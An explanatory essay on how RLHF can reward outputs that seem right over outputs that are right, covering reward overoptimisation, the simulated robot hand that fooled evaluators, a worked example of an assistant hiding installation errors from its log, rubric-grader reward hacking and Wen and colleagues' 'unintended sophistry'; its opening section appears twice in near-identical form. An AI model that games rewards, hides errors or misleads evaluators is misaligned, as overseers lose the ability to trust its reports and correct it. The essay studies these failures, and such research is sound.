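# Evidence that training on human approval teaches models to seem right rather than be right

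## How models are trained on human approval, and how approval can part from correctness

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that score highly on a reward learned from people's judgments. Developers use it for goals that are hard to write down as a formula, such as summarising an article well or answering a question helpfully. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a 2017 paper by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, gave the method its present form and applied it to simulated robots and Atari games. People watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better clip in each pair. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 of these choices, which took a person less than an hour to make. OpenAI then applied the method to language models, and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT.

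RLHF relies on people being able to tell a good output from a bad one. People can easily recognise a backflip, but they find it much harder to judge a legal argument, a long computer program or a summary of an article they have only skimmed. On these harder tasks, the same training could make outputs look better without making them more correct.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Later accounts usually treat the version in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) as standard. The team began with GPT-3, a language model that had learned only to continue text, and hired about 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers. The team then trained GPT-3 to imitate these examples, which produced the starting model.

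Next came the comparisons. For a given prompt a contractor saw between four and nine of the model's outputs and ranked them. A ranking of four outputs contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36, so each session yielded many judgments of the form "A is better than B". The team fitted a second model, the reward model, to these judgments. It reads a prompt and an output and returns a single number. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, ties the numbers to the choices:

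P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two outputs. If they are equal, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 50%. If r(A) is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Only the difference between rewards matters, so a high reward means that people like those who did the ranking would probably prefer the output to the alternatives, not that it is correct. Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer in a pair is often incorrect. Both answers may be wrong, and the evaluator picks the one that is clearer or less wrong.

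In the last stage the model in training, called the policy, writes outputs to new prompts and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then shifts the policy so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. No person judges anything at this point. The score also includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

training score = r(output) − β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model)

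If training has made an output ten times as likely as it was at the start, the logarithm is about 2.3, and the output needs 2.3β of extra reward to offset the penalty. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, wrote that the penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. Developers usually repeat this process several times, collecting new comparisons of the latest policy's outputs.

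### Correctness, human approval and training reward

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities in this procedure that are easy to confuse. Correctness is whether the output is right by a standard more reliable than the evaluator's own judgment, such as a panel of experts with no time limit. Human approval is how often evaluators, typically working alone and with limited time, judge outputs to be right or good. Training reward is the score that the algorithm optimises, usually an automatic stand-in for approval because asking a person about every output would cost too much.

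Reward hacking means raising the training reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. It can happen where the reward model's scores differ from the judgments of the people it imitates, or where those people's judgments are wrong.

Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies to write summaries and let some drift much further than others from the starting model. Annotators liked the summaries better after light optimisation but less after heavy optimisation, although the reward model predicted the opposite, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect more precisely by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human evaluators. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which were used to train smaller reward models. As a policy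 trained against one of these smaller models, its gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. Penalising drift from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping the training early.

Both experiments used the evaluator's judgment as the standard of quality. Stiennon's annotators noticed that the heavily optimised summaries were bad, and Gao's gold model was right by definition, so neither experiment could detect an evaluator's mistake. A policy that fools only the reward model is comparatively easy to deal with, as Wen and colleagues note, because people who recognise a bad output can reject it. They can also rank it last in the next round of comparisons, which corrects the reward model. If the output fools people too, another round of comparisons will reinforce the reward model's mistake.

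*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) gave an early hint of this second problem. Its summarising models mostly copied whole sentences from the source text, and annotators preferred these summaries even to human-written ones. Copying is a safe way to be accurate, but the researchers also suspected that some annotators checked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. When choosing the best of four summaries, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time and with the annotators only 46% (chance would give 25%). They called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of people whose judgments had trained it. The following year, Stiennon and colleagues gave annotators detailed instructions and regular feedback. Annotators and researchers, this time comparing two summaries rather than four, agreed 77% of the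 time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. Better-prepared evaluators can therefore close some of this gap, at least on a task where the researchers can judge the answer.

### How approval can rise while accuracy stands still

Suppose evaluators either accept or reject each output. The approval rate then depends on the model's accuracy, the share of correct outputs that evaluators accept, and the share of wrong outputs that they accept (the false positive rate).

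approval = accuracy × (share of right outputs accepted) + (1 − accuracy) × (false positive rate)

Suppose a model answers 200 questions and gets 100 right. Evaluators accept 80 of the right answers and 40 of the wrong ones, so its approval rate is 120 out of 200, or 60%. After training, its accuracy is still 50% and evaluators still accept 80 of the right answers, but its wrong answers have become more convincing and evaluators now accept 65 of them. Its approval rate rises to 145 out of 200, or 72.5%.

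| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Right outputs accepted | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 65% |
| Approval | 60% | 72.5% |

A developer who saw only the approval figures and assumed that evaluators were as hard to fool as before would conclude that accuracy had risen from 50% to about 81%. These numbers are plausible, since Wen and colleagues measured a rise in the false positive rate from 41.0% to 65.1% in one experiment.

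The formula also implies that the more convincing a model's wrong answers are, the less approval it gains by replacing them with right ones. With a false positive rate of 40%, each extra percentage point of accuracy adds 0.4 points of approval, because it turns an output accepted 40% of the time into one accepted 80% of the time. With a false positive rate of 65%, the same improvement adds only 0.15 points. At that rate, a model that was never right would get 65% approval, more than the honest half-right model had at the start.

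Approval can rise for good reasons. Clearer writing may help evaluators recognise right answers and so accept a larger share of them. The false positive rate can also rise even if a model's wrong answers have become no more convincing. Once the model learns to answer the easy questions, its remaining mistakes are on hard ones, where evaluators are easier to fool. Wen and colleagues guarded against this by computing the rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

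### What a full demonstration has to show

To establish that training on approval taught a model to seem right, an experiment needs evidence for a chain of four links:

1. Evaluators err in a systematic way.
2. The training reward inherits the error.
3. Optimisation exploits it.
4. Real people are then misled more often than they were by the starting model.

Random errors in human judgments do less harm than systematic ones. Christiano and colleagues assumed that an evaluator answers at random 10% of the time. An evaluator who otherwise always picks the better clip will still pick it 95% of the time, and with enough comparisons the reward model recovers the right order. More comparisons do not correct an error that is in the same direction each time. Agreement between annotators does not rule out such an error either. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their contractors agreed with one another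 about 73% of the time, but this measures consistency, and annotators who all miss the same mistake will still agree.

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) give the most thorough catalogue of such errors in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They divide the problems into those that better practice could fix within RLHF and those that would require a different method, though they concede that the boundary is not sharp. The first group includes carelessness, haste and partial observability, where the evaluator sees only part of what determines whether an output is good (as with the simulated robot hand, for which there is also a formal account). The second includes the difficulty of judging hard tasks at all, for which they cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues (2022) in which people with unlimited time missed more than half of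 the critical errors in a model's summaries. It also includes the problem that "Humans can be misled, so their evaluations can be gamed".

In one of their examples, a reward model learns an evaluator's blind spot. Action A is worth 1 to the evaluator, who always recognises its value. Action B is worth 10, but the evaluator recognises this only 40% of the time and otherwise scores it 0. When comparing the two directly, the evaluator therefore prefers A 60% of the time, and a reward model that accurately fits those choices ranks A above B.

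An inherited error may do no damage, because the policy may never find outputs that benefit from it or the drift penalty may hold the policy back. Whether optimisation amplifies the error depends on how strongly the error correlates with high reward, a condition that work on sycophancy has expressed as a covariance. When Wen and colleagues trained a model in the same way but rewarded correctness itself, accuracy improved and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward is the cause, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

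Testing the last link requires human subjects. Simulated evaluators are cheap and can show a reward inheriting an error and a policy exploiting it, but tricks that work on a language model may not work on a person, or the reverse. During training, only the reward model scores the policy, so for the link to hold, a trick that works on the reward model must also work on people who took no part in that stage.

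A model can learn to mislead evaluators without intending to deceive them. The algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely, whatever the reason they scored highly. If confident wrong answers win more comparisons than hesitant wrong answers, they will become more common, and this can happen without the model representing the answers as false or the evaluator as someone to be tricked. In Wen and colleagues' term "unintended sophistry", "unintended" refers to the developers' intentions. The term covers cases in which a model gets better at misleading evaluators although nobody chose the data, the prompts or the reward for that purpose.

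### Automatic tests and AI graders

By 2026 RLHF had become one part of a longer training process. Lambert also describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the answer to a mathematics problem matches the known one or whether code passes its tests. This reward does not depend on anyone's impression of the output, although the tests can be incomplete. For the many tasks that have no such check, developers increasingly use another language model as the judge. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

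In a common setup, the AI judge receives a rubric, a list of criteria for the particular prompt, and the policy's reward is based on the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met. The reward still depends on an evaluator's impression, so the policy could learn to seem right to the judge rather than be right. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the choice of judge changes the trained model even when the criteria stay the same.

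## How models are trained on human approval, and how approval can part from correctness

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that score highly on a reward learned from people's judgments. Developers use it for goals that are hard to write down as a formula, such as summarising an article well or answering a question helpfully. The method took its present form in 2017, when Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied it to simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip in each pair. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 such choices in less than an hour. OpenAI then applied the method to language models, and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT.

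RLHF relies on people being able to tell a good output from a bad one. They can easily recognise a backflip, but it is much harder for them to judge a legal argument, a long computer program or a summary of an article they have only skimmed. On these harder tasks, RLHF could make outputs look better without making them more correct.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Later accounts usually treat the version in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) as standard. The team began with GPT-3, a language model that had learned only to continue text, and hired about 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers. The team then trained GPT-3 to imitate these examples, which produced the starting model.

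Next came the comparisons. For a given prompt a contractor saw between four and nine outputs and ranked them. A ranking of four outputs contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36, so each session yielded many judgments of the form "A is better than B". The team fitted a second model, the reward model, to these judgments. It takes in a prompt and an output and returns a single number. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, ties the numbers to the choices:

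P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two outputs. If they are equal, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Only the gaps between rewards matter, so a high reward means that people like those who did the ranking would probably prefer the output to the alternatives, not that the output is right. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, points out that the chosen answer in a pair is often incorrect. Both answers may be wrong, and the evaluator picks the one that is clearer or less wrong.

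In the last stage the model in training, called the policy, produces outputs for new prompts and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then shifts the policy so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. No person judges anything at this point. The score also includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

training score = r(output) − β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model)

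β sets the weight of the penalty. If training has made an output ten times as likely as it was at the start, the logarithm is about 2.3, and the output needs 2.3β of extra reward to offset the penalty. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave two reasons for the penalty. It stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. Developers usually repeat this process several times, collecting new comparisons on the latest policy's outputs.

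### Correctness, human approval and training reward

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities in this procedure that are easy to confuse. Correctness is whether the output is right, by a standard more reliable than the evaluator's own judgment, such as a panel of experts with no time limit. Human approval is how often evaluators, typically working alone and under a time limit, judge outputs to be right or good. Training reward is the score that the algorithm optimises, usually an automatic stand-in for approval, because asking a person about every output would cost too much.

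Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises the training reward without achieving what developers meant the reward to measure. It can happen because the reward model mispredicts how people would judge an answer, or because those people misjudge whether the answer is correct.

Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies to write summaries and let some drift much further than others from the starting model. Annotators liked the summaries better after light optimisation but less after heavy optimisation, although the reward model predicted the opposite. Eventually, its scores became negatively correlated with human preferences. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in more detail with a simulated evaluator. A large "gold" reward model stood in for human annotators and labelled 100,000 comparisons, which were used to train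 smaller reward models. As a policy trained against one of the smaller models, the gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. Penalising drift from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping the training early.

Both experiments treated the evaluator's judgement as correct, so neither could detect an evaluator's mistake. In one, the annotators noticed that the heavily optimised summaries were bad, and in the other, the gold model was right by definition. Wen and colleagues note that bad outputs are comparatively easy to deal with when only the reward model rates them highly, because people can recognise and reject them. People can also rank these outputs last in the next round of comparisons, which corrects the reward model. If people are misled too, another round will only reinforce the reward model's mistake.

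An early hint of this second problem came from Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Their summarising models mostly copied whole sentences from the source text, and annotators preferred the results even to summaries written by people. Copying is a safe way to be accurate, but the researchers also suspected that some annotators checked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. When choosing the best of four summaries, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time and with the annotators 46% of the time (chance would give 25%). They called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of people whose judgments had trained it. The following year, Stiennon and colleagues gave annotators detailed instructions and regular feedback. Annotators and researchers, now comparing pairs of summaries, agreed 77% of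 the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. So better-prepared evaluators close some of this gap, at least on a task where the researchers can judge the answer.

### How approval can rise while accuracy stands still

If evaluators can only accept or reject each output, the approval rate depends on the model's accuracy, the share of correct outputs they accept, and the share of wrong outputs they accept (the false positive rate).

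approval = accuracy × (share of right outputs accepted) + (1 − accuracy) × (false positive rate)

Suppose a model answers 200 questions and gets 100 right. Evaluators accept 80 of the right answers and 40 of the wrong ones, so approval is 120 out of 200, or 60%. After training, the model still gets 100 right and evaluators still accept 80 of those, but its wrong answers have become more convincing and evaluators now accept 65 of them. Approval has risen to 145 out of 200, or 72.5%, while accuracy is still 50%.

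| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Right outputs accepted | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 65% |
| Approval | 60% | 72.5% |

A developer who saw only the approval figures and assumed that evaluators were as hard to fool as before would conclude that accuracy had risen from 50% to about 81%. The numbers are plausible, since Wen and colleagues measured a rise in the false positive rate from 41.0% to 65.1% in one experiment.

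The formula also implies that the better wrong answers look, the less approval a model gains by replacing them with right ones. With a false positive rate of 40%, each extra percentage point of accuracy raises approval by 0.4 points, because it replaces an output that has a 40% chance of acceptance with one that has an 80% chance. With a false positive rate of 65%, the same improvement raises approval by only 0.15 points. At that rate, a model that was never right would get 65% approval, more than the half-right model had at the outset.

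Approval can rise for good reasons. Clearer writing, for example, may help evaluators recognise right answers, so they accept a larger share of them. The false positive rate can also rise without the model getting better at fooling evaluators. If the model learns to answer the easy questions, its remaining mistakes will be on hard ones, where evaluators are easier to fool anyway. Wen and colleagues guarded against this by computing the rate only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

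### What a full demonstration has to show

To establish that training on approval taught a model to seem right, an experiment needs evidence for a chain of four links:

1. Evaluators err in a systematic way.
2. The training reward inherits the error.
3. Optimisation exploits it.
4. The trained model misleads real people more often than the starting model did.

Systematic errors do more harm than random ones. Christiano and colleagues assumed that an evaluator answers at random 10% of the time. Someone who otherwise always picks the better clip will then still pick it 95% of the time, and with enough comparisons the reward model recovers the right order. Errors that lean the same way each time do not average out. Agreement between annotators does not rule out such errors, because people who share a blind spot will make the same mistakes. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their contractors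 agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which measures consistency rather than correctness.

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) list many such errors in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They separate the problems that better practice could fix within RLHF from those that would require a different method. The first group includes carelessness, haste and partial observability, where the evaluator sees only part of what determines whether an output is good, as happened with a simulated robot hand. The second group includes the difficulty of judging hard tasks, for which they cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues (2022) in which people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. It also includes the problem that "Humans can be misled, so their evaluations can be gamed". They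 concede that the boundary between the groups is not sharp.

One of their examples shows how a reward model can learn an evaluator's blind spot. Action A is worth 1 to the evaluator, who always recognises its value. Action B is worth 10, but the evaluator recognises this only 40% of the time and otherwise scores it 0. The evaluator therefore prefers A in 60% of direct comparisons, and a reward model that accurately fits those choices ranks A above B.

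An inherited error may still do no damage, since the policy must find outputs that score higher because of it, and the drift penalty may limit how far the policy moves toward them. Research on models that agree with mistaken users expresses the condition for amplification as a covariance. When Wen and colleagues trained a model in the same way but rewarded correctness itself, accuracy improved and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often, which points to the flawed reward as the cause rather than reinforcement learning itself.

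Testing whether a policy's tricks fool people requires human subjects. Simulated evaluators are cheap, and experiments with them can establish that a reward inherits an evaluator's error and that a policy exploits it. But some things that fool a language model would not fool a person, and vice versa. The policy also receives scores only from the reward model during training, so the tricks it learns must also work on people who played no part in that stage.

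None of this requires an intention to deceive. The algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely, regardless of why they scored highly. If confident wrong answers win more comparisons than hesitant ones, the confident ones will become more common, whether or not the model represents the answer as false or the evaluator as someone to trick. Wen and colleagues coined the term "unintended sophistry" for cases in which a model gets better at misleading evaluators although its developers did nothing to encourage that. "Unintended" refers to the developers' intentions.

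### Automatic tests and AI graders

By 2026, RLHF had become one part of a longer training process. Lambert describes another part, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether a mathematical answer matches the known one or a piece of code passes its tests. This reward doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the output, although the tests can be incomplete. Many tasks can't be checked this way, so developers often use another language model to judge the output. Lambert says the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

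Developers often give the AI judge a rubric, a list of criteria for the particular prompt, and set the reward to the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met. The reward still depends on the judge's impression, so whether approval matches correctness is as much a question for AI judges as for human ones. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the choice of judge changes the trained model even when the criteria stay the same.

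Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong AI grader, and checked the grader's verdicts against a panel of three leading models. With the weak grader, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. Among the criteria that the weak grader newly credited, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The weak grader often accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, or credited claims that the answers never stated. With the strong grader, the share that all three rejected stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow.

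Even then, AI judges working without a rubric preferred the starting model's answers to the trained model's, which covered more points but were less factually correct. All the judges in these comparisons were language models, so the experiment is evidence about how errors pass into a reward and how a policy exploits them. It does not show whether the answers would have fooled a doctor or a scientist.

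## The simulated robot hand that only seemed to grasp a ball

In an early and often repeated example, OpenAI used people's judgments of short video clips to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand settled between the camera and the ball, where it only looked as if it was holding the ball, and the evaluators were fooled. The developers then added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

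The case comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a blog post of 13 June 2017 announcing the work of Christiano and colleagues. OpenAI described it in a few sentences and a short animation. It did not report how many people judged the clips, how often they accepted a false grasp, or how many training runs ended this way. It also did not report how often the hand really grasped the ball, before or after the developers added the lines. There is therefore no false positive rate to compare with those from later experiments.

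### The study behind the post

The paper by Christiano and colleagues does not report the grasping task in its main text or appendices. Its eight standard robotics tasks are to make simulated bodies run, hop, swim or stand, to balance pendulums, and to move the tip of an arm towards a red dot. The dot task is the closest to grasping, but the arm has nothing to pick up. The researchers also taught three new behaviours, which were the backflip, running on one leg, and keeping level with other cars in a driving game. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's companion post, does not mention the hand either.

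Later retellings nevertheless cite the paper as their source. One is *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind post about AI systems that satisfy the letter of an objective but not its purpose. Another is *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), a survey of cases in which AI systems misled people, which adds that the hand never touched the ball. OpenAI had written just that the robot "only appeared to be grasping it".

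The paper describes how people judged the other robotics tasks, and the grasping task was probably similar. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then compared pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds each. For each pair, they could choose either clip, call a tie or answer "can't tell", and they took three to five seconds on average. Each standard robotics task used 700 human comparisons. The experiments with human feedback each used between several hundred and several thousand comparisons, which took 30 minutes to five hours of a person's time.

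The contractors' instructions read, "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." This discourages guessing but doesn't help when the picture is misleading. Someone who sees the fingers overlap the ball may sincerely believe they witnessed a grasp.

Christiano and colleagues had already considered what evaluators could not see. They removed a penalty for large turning forces from the robotics tasks because those forces are invisible in a video. They also warned contractors that the pendulum would often be off the side of the screen and told them to expect many "can't tell" answers. Evaluators could notice when the pendulum was missing, but they had no reason to think they needed a better view of the hand.

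### Why hovering earned a reward

If a real grasp and a well-placed hover look the same on screen, evaluators will prefer both, equally often, to a clip in which the hand is nowhere near the ball. A reward model that fits these choices will give both a high score. Hovering is also easier, since the hand only has to reach the right spot, while to grasp the ball it must also close around it without knocking it away. A policy that learns by trial and error will probably find the hover first and then repeat it.

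The reward model may have had enough information to tell a real grasp from an apparent one. In the paper's standard robotics tasks, people watched video, but the reward model received the simulator's own readings, such as positions and velocities. If the grasping task was set up the same way, those readings would have shown a gap between the fingers and the ball. But the reward model was trained on people's choices, which did not penalise the gap.

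A failure in the video game Pong had a different cause. Leike and colleagues found that if people stopped giving feedback early in training, the reward model had to estimate the value of situations that nobody had judged. Its estimates were sometimes too high, and one agent learned to hit the ball back and forth endlessly instead of winning points. Further feedback can correct this, because anyone watching can see that the agent is not scoring. More comparisons of the robot hand from the same camera angle, however, would have reinforced the mistake.

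### Whether the robot "learned to fool" people

OpenAI wrote that policies like this one "trick the evaluators". In Krakovna and colleagues' retelling, the agent "learned to fool the human evaluator". This wording is accurate if it means that hovering earned a reward because it made people wrongly believe the hand had grasped the ball. Had the evaluators seen that the hand was empty, they would have preferred other clips, and training would have steered the policy toward different behavior.

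The phrase also suggests that the robot was aware of a person watching and meant to mislead them, and there is no evidence for that. In the paper's set-up, the policy receives readings from its environment and a numerical reward, but no information about a camera or an evaluator. If the grasping task worked the same way, the policy could not have adjusted to a change in the camera's position, and the hand would have kept hovering in the old spot, visibly not holding the ball.

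Park and colleagues count the case as deception, although they say it arose "even without the AI being explicitly aware of the human evaluator". They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than telling the truth. They don't require the system to have beliefs or goals because, they argue, a regular pattern of misleading people does harm either way. Other researchers include intention in the definition, and by their standard the hand would not count as deceptive, at least on the evidence OpenAI published.

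How developers define the problem affects how they would look for it. If they searched such a policy for deceptive intentions, they might find none, even though the policy kept misleading people. They would find the failure immediately if they checked whether the fingers touch the ball.

### A formal account of judging from a partial view

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, built a mathematical model of this kind of failure. They cite the hand as an earlier instance, in which evaluators "misinterpreted the movement". Their model concerns partial observability. The evaluator sees only an image or a log file, say, and forms a belief about what might have produced it. They then judge the outcome by its expected value under that belief:

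apparent value = sum over possible events of (believed probability × true value)

Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so with unlimited comparisons it learns the apparent value, treats it as the true value, and trains the policy to maximise it.

In their main example, an AI assistant installs software and the evaluator sees only the log. Installing a graphics driver earns 1 point. The assistant can stop there or try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics cards. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages, so a failure doesn't appear in the log. People dislike hidden failures, so suppose hiding one subtracts another point. The totals are then 11 for success, 1 for stopping after the driver, −4 for a reported failure and −5 for a hidden one.

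If a log does not mention CUDA, the assistant may have stopped or may have hidden a failure. An evaluator who considers these equally likely scores the log at (1 − 5) / 2 = −2. A reported failure scores −4, so the assistant gets a higher score by hiding errors.

If the installation succeeds half the time, an assistant that reports its errors gets an average reward of (11 − 4) / 2 = 3.5. An assistant that hides them gets (11 − 5) / 2 = 3 but appears to get (11 − 2) / 2 = 4.5. RLHF selects the assistant that hides its errors, although the evaluator would prefer the one that reports them if they could see everything.

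Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The policy that RLHF selects shows it if that policy has a higher apparent value than the truly best policy and the evaluator overestimates it by more on average. Here the evaluator overestimates the error-hiding assistant by 1.5 points and does not overestimate the honest one.

A more suspicious evaluator can remove the incentive to hide errors. If the evaluator thinks a silent log is more than five-in-six likely to conceal a failure, silence looks worse than a reported failure. But suspicion can cause a different problem. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time and the evaluator is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. The assistant should stop after the driver, which earns a certain 1 point, but the evaluator would rate stopping at −4.4. Attempting the installation with errors visible is worth −2.5, and the evaluator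 rates it correctly, so RLHF selects the attempt. The assistant tries an installation that will probably fail, in effect to show that it isn't hiding a failure.

Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. The evaluator underestimates the selected policy by less than it underestimates the best policy, but the selected policy is actually worth less. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, so the supervisor is better informed but there is no time to plan the next step.

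| Assistant's behaviour | True value (50% success, 50% suspicion) | Apparent value | True value (10% success, 90% suspicion) | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and reports errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

They also proved a general result for cases where the same events always look the same to the evaluator. If the policy that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best, then the best-looking policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof rests on an identity:

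apparent value = true value + average overestimation − average underestimation

The best-looking policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the truly best policy, so switching to it must increase overestimation, reduce underestimation, or both.

The hand corresponds to deceptive inflation, with the overlapping fingers in place of the silent log. A second example from Lang and colleagues is even closer to the hand. In that example, successfully installing another package leaves no message in the log, and an evaluator who is 90% confident that silence means success ends up rewarding an assistant that never tries to install it.

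Lang and colleagues tested the theory by training reward models on the choices of a simulated evaluator. As predicted, the resulting policies hid errors in the first situation in the table and made the wasteful attempt in the second. The researchers acknowledge that human evaluators do not calculate expected values over everything that might have happened. The theorem also concerns the best possible policy under the learned reward, which training may never find. They therefore explain why a partial view creates an incentive to mislead, but they did not measure how often trained models act on it.

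### What the white lines fixed

OpenAI's fix changed what the evaluators could see. It didn't change the training method or ask them to be more careful or suspicious. If the fix worked as OpenAI implied, the evaluators had understood the task all along and only had trouble judging depth.

Changing the algorithm instead is harder. Lang and colleagues gave the learning algorithm an exact description of what the simulated evaluator believed on seeing each log, so that it could allow for the evaluator's mistakes. This produced the truly best policy in three of four tests, though they put one of those successes down to luck. It failed in the example where the installation fails half the time and the assistant hides the errors when it does. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors, so no number of comparisons could reveal how the evaluator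 would value the two cases separately. With real people, developers would also have to work out what each evaluator believes.

The white lines were a simple solution because the developers knew what a real grasp looks like, so they could recognise the failure and work out what information was missing. In a simulator, they could also have moved the camera or read off the distance between the hand and the ball. Developers who cannot tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one may not realise that anything needs fixing, or know what to show the evaluator. Even a complete view may not be enough, since a person can see every line of a long program and still miss the bug.

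Where full observation is possible but takes a lot of time or money, Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few fully informed judgments with many less informed ones. They also suggest letting evaluators query the model for information it has, though nobody has found a reliable way to extract it.

In later robotics research, AI models have taken over some of the judging. *RoboReward* (2026) tested how well models that interpret video could supply rewards for training real robots. One of them, Google DeepMind's robotics model Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, gave full marks to a robot that ended up holding a toy monkey above a towel without clearly putting it down, and only two out of five to a robot that had opened a drawer as instructed. The researchers warn that rewarding failures can reinforce the wrong behaviour during training. Unlike the evaluators' mistakes in 2017, these were easy for a person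 watching the same video to catch.

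## Wrong answers argued more convincingly: the 2024 reading-comprehension experiment and its re-run

Evaluators in the reading-comprehension experiment by Wen and colleagues had the passage that settled each question on their screen, whereas the people who judged the robot hand could not see the gap between its fingers and the ball. The evaluators had three minutes per answer. After RLHF the model was right about as often as before, but evaluators approved of its answers more often. They accepted about two-thirds of its wrong answers, up from less than half.

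In December 2025 another team re-ran the training and reported that the original code had cut off most of each story before the model read it and had given the reward model none of the story. When they supplied whole stories and used a newer model, RLHF made the answers more accurate. The two teams disagree about whether the original experiment shows what ordinary RLHF does, or only what it does to a model that has little chance of being right.

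### What counts as unintended sophistry

For Wen and colleagues, behavior that exploits a reward model counts as unintended sophistry only if it also misleads real people. Many earlier cases of reward hacking misled nobody. For example, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle and hit the same target repeatedly. Its designers had not wanted this, but anyone watching could see that the boat was not racing.

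Other researchers had built misleading models on purpose. Some trained a model to write subtly insecure code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt, and others used rewards designed to be exploited. Wen and colleagues call this intended sophistry. They doubt that lessons from it carry over to models that learn to mislead without anyone intending it, and a detection test in the programming half of their study supports this doubt.

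Their claim to have found an unintended case therefore depends on the training having been ordinary. They describe it as "a standard RLHF pipeline", but the researchers who re-ran the experiment dispute that description.

### Training a model to answer and argue

The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of long passages with multiple-choice questions. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words. Three to five people with no time limit had established the right answer to each question. Wen and colleagues cut the four options to two, keeping the right answer and the wrong answer with the most votes. The model had to choose one and argue for it, so guessing would be right half the time.

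The team started with Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, and trained it to imitate 531 examples of answers with arguments. They then trained it further in two separate ways, each with its own reward model.

The task-specific reward model learned from 8,525 human judgments of arguments about questions like these. People wrote some of the arguments, and GPT-4 wrote the rest. The judgments came from an earlier debate experiment that used the same passages. Its evaluators were told to do their best and had no time limit.

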